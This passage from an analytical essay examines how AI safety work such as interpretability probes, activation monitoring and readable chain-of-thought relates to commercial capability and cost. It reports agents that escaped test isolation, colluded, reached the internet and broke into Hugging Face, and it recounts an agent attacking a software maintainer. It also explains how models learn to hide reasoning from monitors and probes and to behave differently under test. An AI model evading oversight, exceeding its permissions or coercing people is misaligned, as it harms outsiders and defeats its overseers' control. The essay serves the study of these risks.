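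Companies still use such safeguards, partly to meet conditions they have set for releasing their models. Sharma and colleagues developed their classifiers under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to reducing the risk of misuse as its models become more capable. A safeguard that meets such a condition helps the company release its models, for as long as the company keeps the condition or a regulator imposes one.

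Lawsuits give sellers another reason to protect people who are not paying them. This incentive is strongest when the victim can trace the harm to a particular model, for example when a chatbot encourages someone to hurt themselves. It is weaker for the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. Safeguards against those disasters have the greatest need to be cheap to run, since few customers would pay extra for them.

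## Interpretability and its uses in building models

The probe that lets Anthropic's newer classifiers run on so little compute came out of interpretability research. Developers have also begun to train models on what they find inside them, which can improve the product in the same step. Interpretability otherwise looks like the kind of safety work most separable from product improvement, because examining a model does not change it.

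### Probes

While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are called *activations*. A probe uses them to estimate whether some property is present, such as whether the model is making a false statement. The simplest version is:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w contains a weight for each one, b is a constant, and σ is the function that reward models use to turn a score into a probability. Suppose a layer has only two activations, h = (2, 1), and the probe has w = (1.5, −1) and b = −1. Then w · h + b = 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so p = σ(1) ≈ 0.73, which is the probe's estimate of the chance of a false statement.

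Researchers find w and b by running the model on examples they have already labelled and adjusting w and b until the predictions fit the labels. OpenAI, like Anthropic, uses probes for monitoring. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes them as the first layer of the system that monitors the company's own use of its models, before an AI reviewer.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the model behaves differently.

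### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only the properties that researchers thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that splits activations into many *features* without being given a list of concepts first. It does this in two steps:

f = ReLU(Wh + c)

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The first step calculates how strongly each feature is active, using learned weights W and constants c. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second step tries to rebuild the activations by adding up the features' directions, d₁ to dₙ, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts all of these to reduce:

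loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second, weighted by λ, penalises using many features at once. Suppose h = (3, 4) and the available feature directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild h exactly from the first two, with strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with strength 5. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7 for the first solution and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single feature.

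Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, often with an AI model's help. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled one feature from Google's small Gemma-2B model "information related to rewards programs and benefits" on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features. Such labels are guesses from examples, and a feature may also respond to things its label leaves out.

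### Circuit tracing and steering

Circuit tracing follows how features in one layer activate features in later layers. In 2025 Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it used Texas as an intermediate step.

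Steering changes the activations while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction of some concept and α sets how far to push h along it. In the probe example above, adding (−1, 0) to h gives (1, 1) and lowers the probe's estimate from 73% to 38%. If the rest of the network depends on the same direction, its answer will change too. Steering changes the model's answers without changing its parameters, so it can directly affect usefulness. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, has sold steering as a product. According to Contrary Research, Goodfire's Ember service, launched in December 2024, let customers adjust features that sparse autoencoders had found in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

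### The search for spillovers

The argument that interpretability is separable is based on its record. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote that they knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. Stephen Casper, a researcher they consulted, added that most methods for making a network easier to understand make it perform worse. Most advances in capability have come from broad insights and trial and error, without a detailed understanding of networks.

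Hobbhahn and Chan knew of two exceptions, H3 and Hyena. Both replace most or all of a language model's attention, the mechanism that compares each token with earlier ones. The computing needed for attention grows in proportion to n², where n is the length of the text, while H3's alternative grows in proportion to n log n. If a text grows from 1,000 tokens to 100,000, attention needs 10,000 times as much computing and the alternative about 167 times as much.

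The H3 paper, from December 2022, drew on Anthropic's study of *induction heads*. These are parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. If "Mrs Okafor" appears early in a story, an induction head helps the model follow a later "Mrs" with "Okafor". The H3 paper used small tasks of this kind to find what earlier alternatives to attention could not do, and then introduced a layer that could do it. Hyena, by Poli and colleagues, built on H3 in 2023.

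It is less clear that capabilities advanced as a result. Chan argued in the comments on *Interpretability externalities case study*, a LessWrong post about H3, that none of the advances credited to interpretability had contributed to the best models or had clearly persisted as models grew. Later developments have weakened this claim more than the rest of his argument. Mamba, a later design by one of H3's creators and a colleague, uses layers partly based on H3's, and companies including Nvidia and IBM have released models that combine Mamba layers with attention.

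Stronger evidence of spillover than a citation would show that an interpretability finding changed a design, that the change improved results for the same amount of computing, including in large models, and that other people would not soon have made the same change anyway. The H3 paper reports the first of these. The last is doubtful, because work on this family of designs was already under way before Anthropic described induction heads, and checking whether a model can recall an earlier word is a fairly obvious test.

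The spillover is also far larger if interpretability includes the study of attention, rather than only features and circuits. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford credits the study of attention with many fundamental improvements to models. This work includes research on attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention despite carrying little meaning. Potts accepts that much of it was informal analysis, unlike the structured methods described above.

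Published papers may also miss the most common kind of use. Hobbhahn and Chan pointed out that a tool for checking whether a network has learned a concept would help developers improve the network faster. A company that used such a tool to fix a commercial model would have little reason to say so. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at several AI companies and universities, discusses better training and more efficient operation of models among the field's possible uses.

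### Whether to publish

Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that no single rule could determine whether to publish interpretability research. Publication lets more people build on the work, attracts newcomers and exposes mistakes. But most readers of a machine learning paper care more about capability than alignment, and nobody can take back a finding once it is published. They recommended sharing work that could greatly advance capabilities with a few trusted people first, and publishing the rest widely. They considered probes fairly safe to publish and basic discoveries about how networks work riskier. A few findings probably account for most of the benefit and harm, so five harmless publications are weak evidence that a major one would also be harmless.

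They also thought that as tools became more useful for alignment, they would probably become more useful for capabilities too. If so, the lack of spillover up to 2023 might only mean that the tools were still poor. A commenter on the post argued that if a tool explained AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, so well that a programmer could rewrite it by hand, the tool would surely help people build better systems. The commenter thought alignment needed that level of understanding, and compared such knowledge to quantum mechanics, which does not divide into one branch for reactors and another for bombs.

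Others replied that publishing would speed up interpretability much more than capabilities, because far fewer people worked on it. Another commenter quoted the writer 1a3orn, who expected interpretability tools to improve mainly through use by thousands of people, as other software does. He would rather have capabilities six months further ahead and everyone able to look inside their models than have neither.

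To follow the advice to hold back risky findings, researchers must recognise them in advance, which the commenter who gave the AlphaGo example thought was rarely possible. Two other commenters suggested a way to measure interpretability's influence. They discussed betting on whether good machine learning engineers would name any work by Chris Olah, a founder of the field, if asked for the ten most useful things to read. Such a survey would pick up some influence that citations miss, although engineers may not remember where their ideas came from.

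### A turn to practical tasks

Researchers had put more hope in sparse autoencoders than in any other interpretability method. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than plain probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and the team moved effort away from autoencoders. One likely reason is that an autoencoder loses any information it fails to reconstruct, while a probe works on the original activations. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, summarizing a later interview with the team's leader, also reported that probes had beaten more elaborate techniques and that autoencoders had strengths but had not met early expectations.

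The team now chooses problems that matter, that suit its skills and that it can test on current models, as its leader explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. For example, it steers models so that they do not think they are being tested, which makes safety tests more realistic. He also told 80,000 Hours about a model that appeared to be acting to preserve itself, but which the team found was just confused.

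Practical work is easier to evaluate, but many practical goals are also commercial. In 2023, one contributor to Hobbhahn and Chan's post worried about a field whose members gained status by making models better. By contrast, Goodfire's chief scientist argues in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that interpretability has lacked a clear standard of progress, and that one good standard is whether it helps developers train models with the properties they want.

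Investors have backed this idea. Latent Space, a technology podcast, reported that Goodfire had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* described talks about buying Goodfire. OpenAI's leaders held them after that summer's security breaches, when its staff were struggling to understand what its AI had done. Goodfire reportedly declined. Interpretability can also help AI get deployed where the law requires explainable decisions, as it does for some assessments cited by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

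### Using a probe as the reward

Goodfire has also used probes to train a model to invent fewer facts. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, started with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model, and about 20,000 prompts that call for long factual answers. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked the answers with web search, and the researchers trained probes to predict its verdicts. They then used the probes as follows:

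1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
2. When the second probe flags a claim, the model chooses whether to keep, withdraw or correct it, and writes a remark saying so.
3. A third probe grades withdrawals and a fourth grades corrections. Both use the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the remark.
4. Reinforcement learning makes remarks with high grades more likely. The reward also depends on whether the remark is clear and relevant.

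The probes can keep working after training, so the researchers tested several combinations:

| System | Reduction in false claims left uncorrected |
|---|---|
| Trained model without probes | 10% |
| Original model with probes, remarks inserted in its answers | 31% |
| Trained model with probes, remarks inserted | 57% |
| The same, choosing the best of 32 remarks each time | 58% |

The headline figure of 58% is for the whole system. The trained model alone made only 10% fewer false claims, while probes and inserted remarks achieved a 31% reduction without any training. Inserting the remarks helps because the model is less likely to build on a false claim it has just withdrawn. The probes caught only 56% of the trained model's false claims, and the model dealt properly with only 58% of those.

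The alignment tax was small. Across ten standard tests, the largest change was a two-point drop on MMLU, a broad exam, and the score on GPQA rose by one point. The model made about 63 factual claims per answer both before and after training, so it did not avoid errors by saying less. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost roughly $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimated that grading with Gemini and web search would have cost about $344,000.

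Customers want models to invent fewer facts, so this use of interpretability improves both alignment and usefulness, for the same reason that preference training does. If the developer had only recorded the probes' estimates, it could have monitored the model for false claims, but the model itself would not have changed.

### Can a model learn to evade the probe?

Many safety researchers object to this kind of training, which they call "The Most Forbidden Technique". The LessWrong post *Goodfire and training on interpretability* summarises their worry that pressure to score well on an interpretability technique eventually makes the technique worse. If a developer penalises a model for bad thoughts, the model may end up having the same thoughts in a form the detector misses. The same worry applies to penalising what a model writes in its chain of thought.

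The probe formula shows how this could happen. Suppose a developer adds the probe's estimate, p, to the training loss and lets training adjust the activations directly. The quickest way to lower p is to move h against w, as in the steering example, where moving h from (2, 1) to (1, 1) cut the estimate from 73% to 38%. In a real model with thousands of activations, later layers could learn to get the same information from other directions. The model would then make the same false statements, but the probe would detect fewer of them.

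Goodfire accepts that simple versions of the method fail in this way, so it ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the model. The model in training can alter the copy's activations only through the words it writes, so it cannot directly hide information from the probes. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the paper, reports that changing behaviour was much easier for the model than changing its internal representations. When Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations, the probes were about as good at choosing remarks as before.

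This result is encouraging, but it comes from one fairly small model trained for 360 steps, and the comparison of the two sets of activations used a single training run. Gemini also provided both the labels for the probes and the final scores, so if it consistently accepted some kind of false claim, neither the labels nor the scores would reveal the error. We can also infer little about probes for deception from a probe for factual errors that still works after training, because training a model not to deceive might more easily teach it to hide its intentions than to change them.

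A frozen copy does not protect against a poor choice of signal either. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a 2026 study of a robot-control model, took its reward from sparse autoencoder features that were associated with success in a small pilot. A program that chose among the model's proposed movements easily found ones with a much higher reward, but the robot did not succeed more often. The model had received no extra training, so it had not learned to evade the reward; the features were correlated with success but did not cause it.

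Goodfire's longer-term plan is to control what a model learns from each example. If a model trains on maths solutions written in pirate slang, it gets better at maths and also starts to talk like a pirate. The company can split this change to the model into labelled features, and wants to keep the maths and discard the slang. Deleting the directions that represent the slang from each training step does not work, because training still rewards the slang, so the model finds another way to represent it. Goodfire says other algorithms do work. One commenter on the LessWrong post thought this approach might be fundamentally different from penalising bad thoughts, but did not know whether it was different enough.

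### Keeping a separate test

Part of this dispute is about what interpretability is for. Amodei has proposed using it as a test set, an independent check that developers do not train on. If developers train on a test, they can no longer rely on it to measure what a model has learned. Hobbhahn and Chan similarly warned in 2023 that developers might train against published tests for deception and end up with models that fail in ways the tests do not cover.

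Goodfire suggests using different tools for training a model and for examining it before release. The training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, while the examination before release can be much slower and more thorough. Goodfire acknowledges that the most successful tools share assumptions about how networks represent concepts, so a model that learned to evade one might evade others too. The company describes all such solutions as hypothetical until researchers have tested them extensively.

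A developer can also use probes to choose training data, which puts less pressure on the probes. Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model that had begun to comply with some harmful requests after preference training. Goodfire used a probe to find the examples responsible. Removing them and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63% without harming general performance, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those examples instead reduced it by 78%. The developer applies the probe to the data once, so the model cannot adapt to it answer by answer, though repeated rounds of filtering would increase the pressure.

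Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* predicts from a preference dataset which behaviours training will strengthen. Ai2, which develops Olmo, reported in September 2026 that Goodfire had used the method on Olmo 3. Preference training had made that model more capable but also more willing to give dangerous instructions when a user presented the request as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the problem to examples that preferred the harmful answer, and tested changes meant to remove it while keeping the gains in capability. The method also predicted a behaviour that developers would be unlikely to test for: the model would become more willing to write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. A developer could use the same method to look for unwanted effects that matter only to customers, such as overly long answers.

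### Interpretability inside OpenAI

Audits are the use of interpretability closest to pure inspection. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from within the company. Three of them do not specialise in interpretability. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month investigation by a team of six into whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking.

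Goodfire is the fourth, and its researchers will analyse the models' internals. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the main objective as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them for safety improvements, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, but he welcomed the extra help with interpretability.

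He and others were more critical of the programme's limits. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the pilot fell far short of that promise. Apollo Research, for example, may publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions.

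Even an audit may make a model more capable once the developer acts on it, because debugging a training run can improve both capability and safety. The developer's response to a finding also affects whether the audit can be repeated. Suppose a probe suggests that one of OpenAI's training runs is making a model deceptive. If OpenAI traces this to a faulty grader and repairs it, it can reasonably use the same probe to test the next version. If OpenAI instead adds the probe's score to the reward, it will need a different test to check whether the model is still deceptive.

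## Monitoring AI agents and keeping their reasoning readable

An agent may work for hours and encounter situations that no audit covered, so developers also monitor agents as they work. They mostly do this with other AI models that read the agents' actions and often their chains of thought. Such monitoring is one type of *control protocol*, a method meant to keep the use of a model safe even if the model is untrustworthy.

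Monitoring uses computing power, but it may let developers and customers trust agents with work they otherwise wouldn't. The readable chain of thought was a by-product of a more capable kind of model, but keeping it readable may now reduce performance.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills in which each agent had to find a secret answer by exploiting flaws in software. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. They then searched other companies' systems for solutions, and later took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

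The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they kept going because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in gained them nothing.

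OpenAI was already monitoring many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this sort of behaviour.

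An alert also helps only if it reaches someone who acts on it. In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a security tool had raised another alert on 27 June.

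OpenAI ran ExploitGym without some of the protections its customers already had, because it wanted to find out what the models were capable of. In a later OpenAI test, adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products or customers' data. The main outside victim was Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

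### What OpenAI monitors, and the cost

OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). It was also responding to early tests suggesting that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release and put its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence that its models were aligned.

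In the new monitoring system, detectors check a model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which examine the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, the requirement covers all tool use, including everyday work inside the company.

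OpenAI estimates the monitoring overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its parameters, so:

monitoring cost = 0.2 × cost of the inference watched

Monitoring a job that needs $1,000 of inference costs another $200. If the job is a training run that spends $600 on inference and $400 on adjusting parameters, monitoring adds only $120. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, pointed out that OpenAI's whole inference bill rises by less than 20%, though he still considered the overhead a substantial tax. If OpenAI monitored a quarter of its internal inference, its internal inference bill would rise by 5%.

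OpenAI bears this cost. In August, a spokesperson said the overhead was for internal research and would not be passed on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But when OpenAI released Astra in September, it extended similar monitoring to all customers' use of the model with tools, at what its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls a "significant compute cost". Because the August assurance was about research, it does not settle who pays for monitoring customers' agents, and a company can always recover such a cost through its general prices.

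The overhead may well fall, as it did for Anthropic's classifiers against weapons misuse. But keeping it low may be harder for agents, because a monitor has to process a long series of actions as well as the text.

Delays can cost more than the monitoring itself. Suppose a training run uses 10,000 chips that each cost $2 an hour. A false alarm that stops it for three hours wastes $60,000 if the company has nothing else to run on those chips. OpenAI reported that its stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts quoted in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) estimated that the computing for its investigation of the break-in alone cost $4 million to $15 million.

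### Anthropic's own pause

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that, days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic was insisting its safeguards were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. But on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training.

Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, reported that Anthropic had stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks after incidents in which its agents acted without permission during security tests. The company used the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolation of its test environments. Anthropic had argued that growing capabilities gave it no reason to pause as long as it followed its safeguards. Pausing some training to improve those safeguards does not quite contradict that argument.

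Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both since slowed down again. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. At the end of November, Anthropic said it would not begin pretraining its next model until at least January, though no incident had prompted the delay. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described them as competing to look attentive to safety without losing customers to a more capable rival.

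### What a watched agent is worth

The benefits of monitoring can outweigh its overhead if it makes people willing to delegate more to AI agents. Amelia Glaese, a research vice-president at OpenAI, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that as models do more by themselves, "we have to be able to trust them more" (quoted in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

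Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the fullest business case for this in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026). He argued that companies should treat every advanced model like an employee with access to important systems. Such an employee can do damage without being malicious, by making a mistake or falling under an attacker's control. Companies already deal with this risk by checking identities, limiting what each person can access and keeping logs. Nadella wants the equivalent controls for AI to sit outside the model, where the model cannot change them.

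Nadella has proposed an emergency brake that would let an authorised person stop a model in the middle of a task. He also wants a tamper-proof, human-readable record of every meaningful action, and he wants no model to check its own work (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). A company could accept all of these proposals without believing that AI might one day escape human control, because the same measures help when an agent pays the wrong invoice.

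Nadella's post is good evidence of what a large buyer and seller of AI thinks companies need, but it does not show that companies will pay for it. Better evidence would be a customer that paid more for an agent with logs and a way to stop it, or one that let an agent make payments only after both were in place.

Whether such a customer saves money depends on what the monitoring replaces. Suppose monitoring a company's invoice-processing agent costs $200, and having an employee check the agent's work costs $600. If the company trusts the monitor enough to drop the employee's check, it saves $400. If it keeps both, it spends an extra $200, although the monitor may still prevent a costly mistake.

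This reasoning applies only to monitoring customers' own agents. Few customers would pay extra for OpenAI to monitor its internal tests, since that mostly protects OpenAI and outsiders such as Hugging Face. But if OpenAI keeps to its policy of holding back a training run until its safeguards are good enough, better monitoring lets it train the next model sooner.

### Readable reasoning as a free by-product

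A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token it writes, which is not enough for a hard problem. A reasoning model can solve harder problems by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, much as a person does long multiplication on paper. Anyone who can read what the model writes can follow at least some of its work.

Developers built reasoning models to get better answers, and in doing so also gained a way to monitor them. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives this and RLHF as examples of safety progress that was "very intertwined with general AI progress". In both cases, the safety benefit and the gain in usefulness came from the same step.

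A model's written reasoning can be useful without being a perfect account of how the model reasoned. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes *faithfulness*, whether the text reflects how the model reasoned, from *monitorability*, whether a monitor can use the text to detect dangerous behavior. A model might misreport why it chose one restaurant over another and still write out its plan before deceiving a user. Monitorability requires that whenever a harmful act takes reasoning, the incriminating part appears in a form the monitor can read.

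Making a model more capable does not guarantee that it becomes easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) followed small open models through reinforcement learning and found only a weak and inconsistent relationship between capability and monitorability. On maths problems, monitorability rose with capability in one model but fell in another. Training on instruction-following alone made models highly monitorable, but one of them became much worse at its tasks.

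### Why developers try not to train on the reasoning

If a monitor can read a model's plan to cheat, developers can penalise the model for having it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising these "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and taught the models to hide their intent.

For example, suppose a model earns one point for passing a set of tests, honest attempts pass 30% of the time, and cheating attempts always pass. The developer then deducts a point whenever the chain of thought contains a plan to cheat.

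| What the model does | Average score without the penalty | Average score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | 1 | 1 |

The model gains from leaving its cheating out of its reasoning only when the penalty applies. Unmentioned cheating then scores highest, so training favours behaviour that the monitor cannot detect.

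OpenAI therefore tries to reward only the results of reasoning, not the text itself. Pachocki writes that this was the main reason the company hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview, its first reasoning model. If customers could read it, OpenAI would come under pressure to make it pleasant and presentable. A lesser reason was to stop competitors from training their own models on it. Nadella calls transparent reasoning "non-negotiable", but a customer who insists on seeing the reasoning may give the developer a motive to tidy it up, which would make it less useful as evidence.

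The rule is also becoming harder to keep because agents now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, and developers have to supervise those messages. Anthropic faced a version of this problem when it added monitoring to its training environments. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the company modified the monitoring classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

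### The monitorability tax

The *monitorability tax* is the performance or money a developer gives up to keep a model's reasoning readable. Longer chains of thought generally give a monitor more evidence, so a developer can use a smaller model that reasons for longer. If a large model does a job for $1,000 with little written reasoning, and a smaller one does it equally well for $1,150 with much more, the tax is $150. Monitoring the smaller model at 20% of its cost adds another $230.

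OpenAI's measurements of Astra suggest that this tax is starting to matter. In its tests, a model performs a task and a second model, acting as the monitor, answers a question about what it did. The score combines two rates:

score = share of real cases detected × share of other cases correctly cleared

A monitor that detects 80% of real cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. Monitors given only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, and OpenAI attributes most of the overall decline to Astra's shorter chains of thought, which often leave out the evidence a monitor needs. Monitors given only the models' actions did better on Astra, but those given everything generally did worse.

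Shorter reasoning makes Astra harder to monitor, but customers will like it because it is cheaper and faster. Astra can also do far more without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggested that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. Pachocki expects this problem to grow because better pretraining makes models smarter even without written reasoning.

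Astra also has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI gave models questions and told them how to write their reasoning, for example using only lowercase letters. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 complied in 1.7% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, while Astra did so in 60.9%. This is a warning sign, because a model that can reshape its reasoning on request might be able to disguise it. Astra still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks.

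OpenAI justified the release partly by Astra's better behaviour. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop is encouraging, but the count relies on monitoring, which is less dependable with Astra. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra still had fewer flags when OpenAI excluded those tasks.

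### The dispute over Astra's design

Days before Astra's release, The Information reported that part of the model used *recurrent depth*, a design that repeats some of its internal calculations before writing the next token. A 60-layer network normally does 60 layers of calculation per token. If it runs the middle 20 layers four times instead of once, it does 40 + (4 × 20) = 120 layers of calculation. The repetition adds no parameters and produces no text for a monitor to read.

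*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies in which networks with this design matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing. At those rates, a $1,000 job would cost $100 to $500. A developer that refused to use the design would therefore forgo $500 to $900 in savings, which is 2.5 to 4.5 times the $200 needed to monitor the job. These figures come from research models, and OpenAI used the design in only part of Astra, so its own saving may be much smaller.

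Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, warned that the change could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", according to Tech Brew. Another critic, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, pointed out that investigators had relied on the agents' chains of thought to work out what happened at Hugging Face. Several experts in Kahn's report were less worried about Astra itself than about the possibility that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until none of a model's reasoning was readable.

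Pachocki replied that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring the chain of thought, and he and his colleagues said they had limited the design to keep Astra's reasoning readable. He expected monitoring to become harder anyway, for reasons unrelated to the architecture. The system card partly supports him. In it, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes in architecture do not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. But OpenAI also found that this control rose together with the ability to work without written reasoning, which extra internal calculation should improve. To separate the architecture's effect from other causes, outsiders would need to compare Astra with an otherwise identical model without the loops.

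Customers are putting conflicting pressures on developers. Kahn reports that many businesses complain about the cost of the best models, which favours the cheaper design. But Nadella wrote that "neuralese", a nickname for reasoning that a model never puts into words, cannot be an excuse for opacity.

A compromise between monitorability and capability might be possible. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) proposes building models from specialised modules, only some of which run for each token. It estimates from similar designs that the loss of capability would be equivalent to a few percentage points of cost, which lower running costs might offset. However, the design might need more parameters in total, and developers would have to pay to label its training data.

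OpenAI has promised not to let monitoring deteriorate beyond a certain limit unless it finds another way to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. Its competitors are not bound by that limit, so Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide technical standard.

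## Training and testing against failures that customers do not see

If monitoring becomes harder, as Pachocki expects, developers will depend more on models that behave well when nobody can check them. Producing such models takes extra training and testing, and customers may never notice whether the training worked.

### Why these failures have no price

Some failures are too rare for a customer to notice. Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful once in every 100,000 tasks. A company that gives it 1,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing this happen. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 tasks in a row without a failure, because:

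(1 − 1/100,000)^300,000 ≈ 0.05

Even developers can miss rare failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained access to outside organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It did not find the fourth, from January, until August because it had overlooked a batch of transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

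A model may also hide its failures. It might conceal an aim of its own, sabotage its work, or behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares such a model to a stock trader who breaks the law and covers it up very well. This trader looks just as honest to an outsider as a law-abiding colleague, and more effective, so a customer who judges by results would hire the lawbreaker.

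Other failures are easy to see but harm someone who is not the customer. Anthropic (2026) cites an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The maintainer had not chosen the agent, so he could not respond by switching to a different one.

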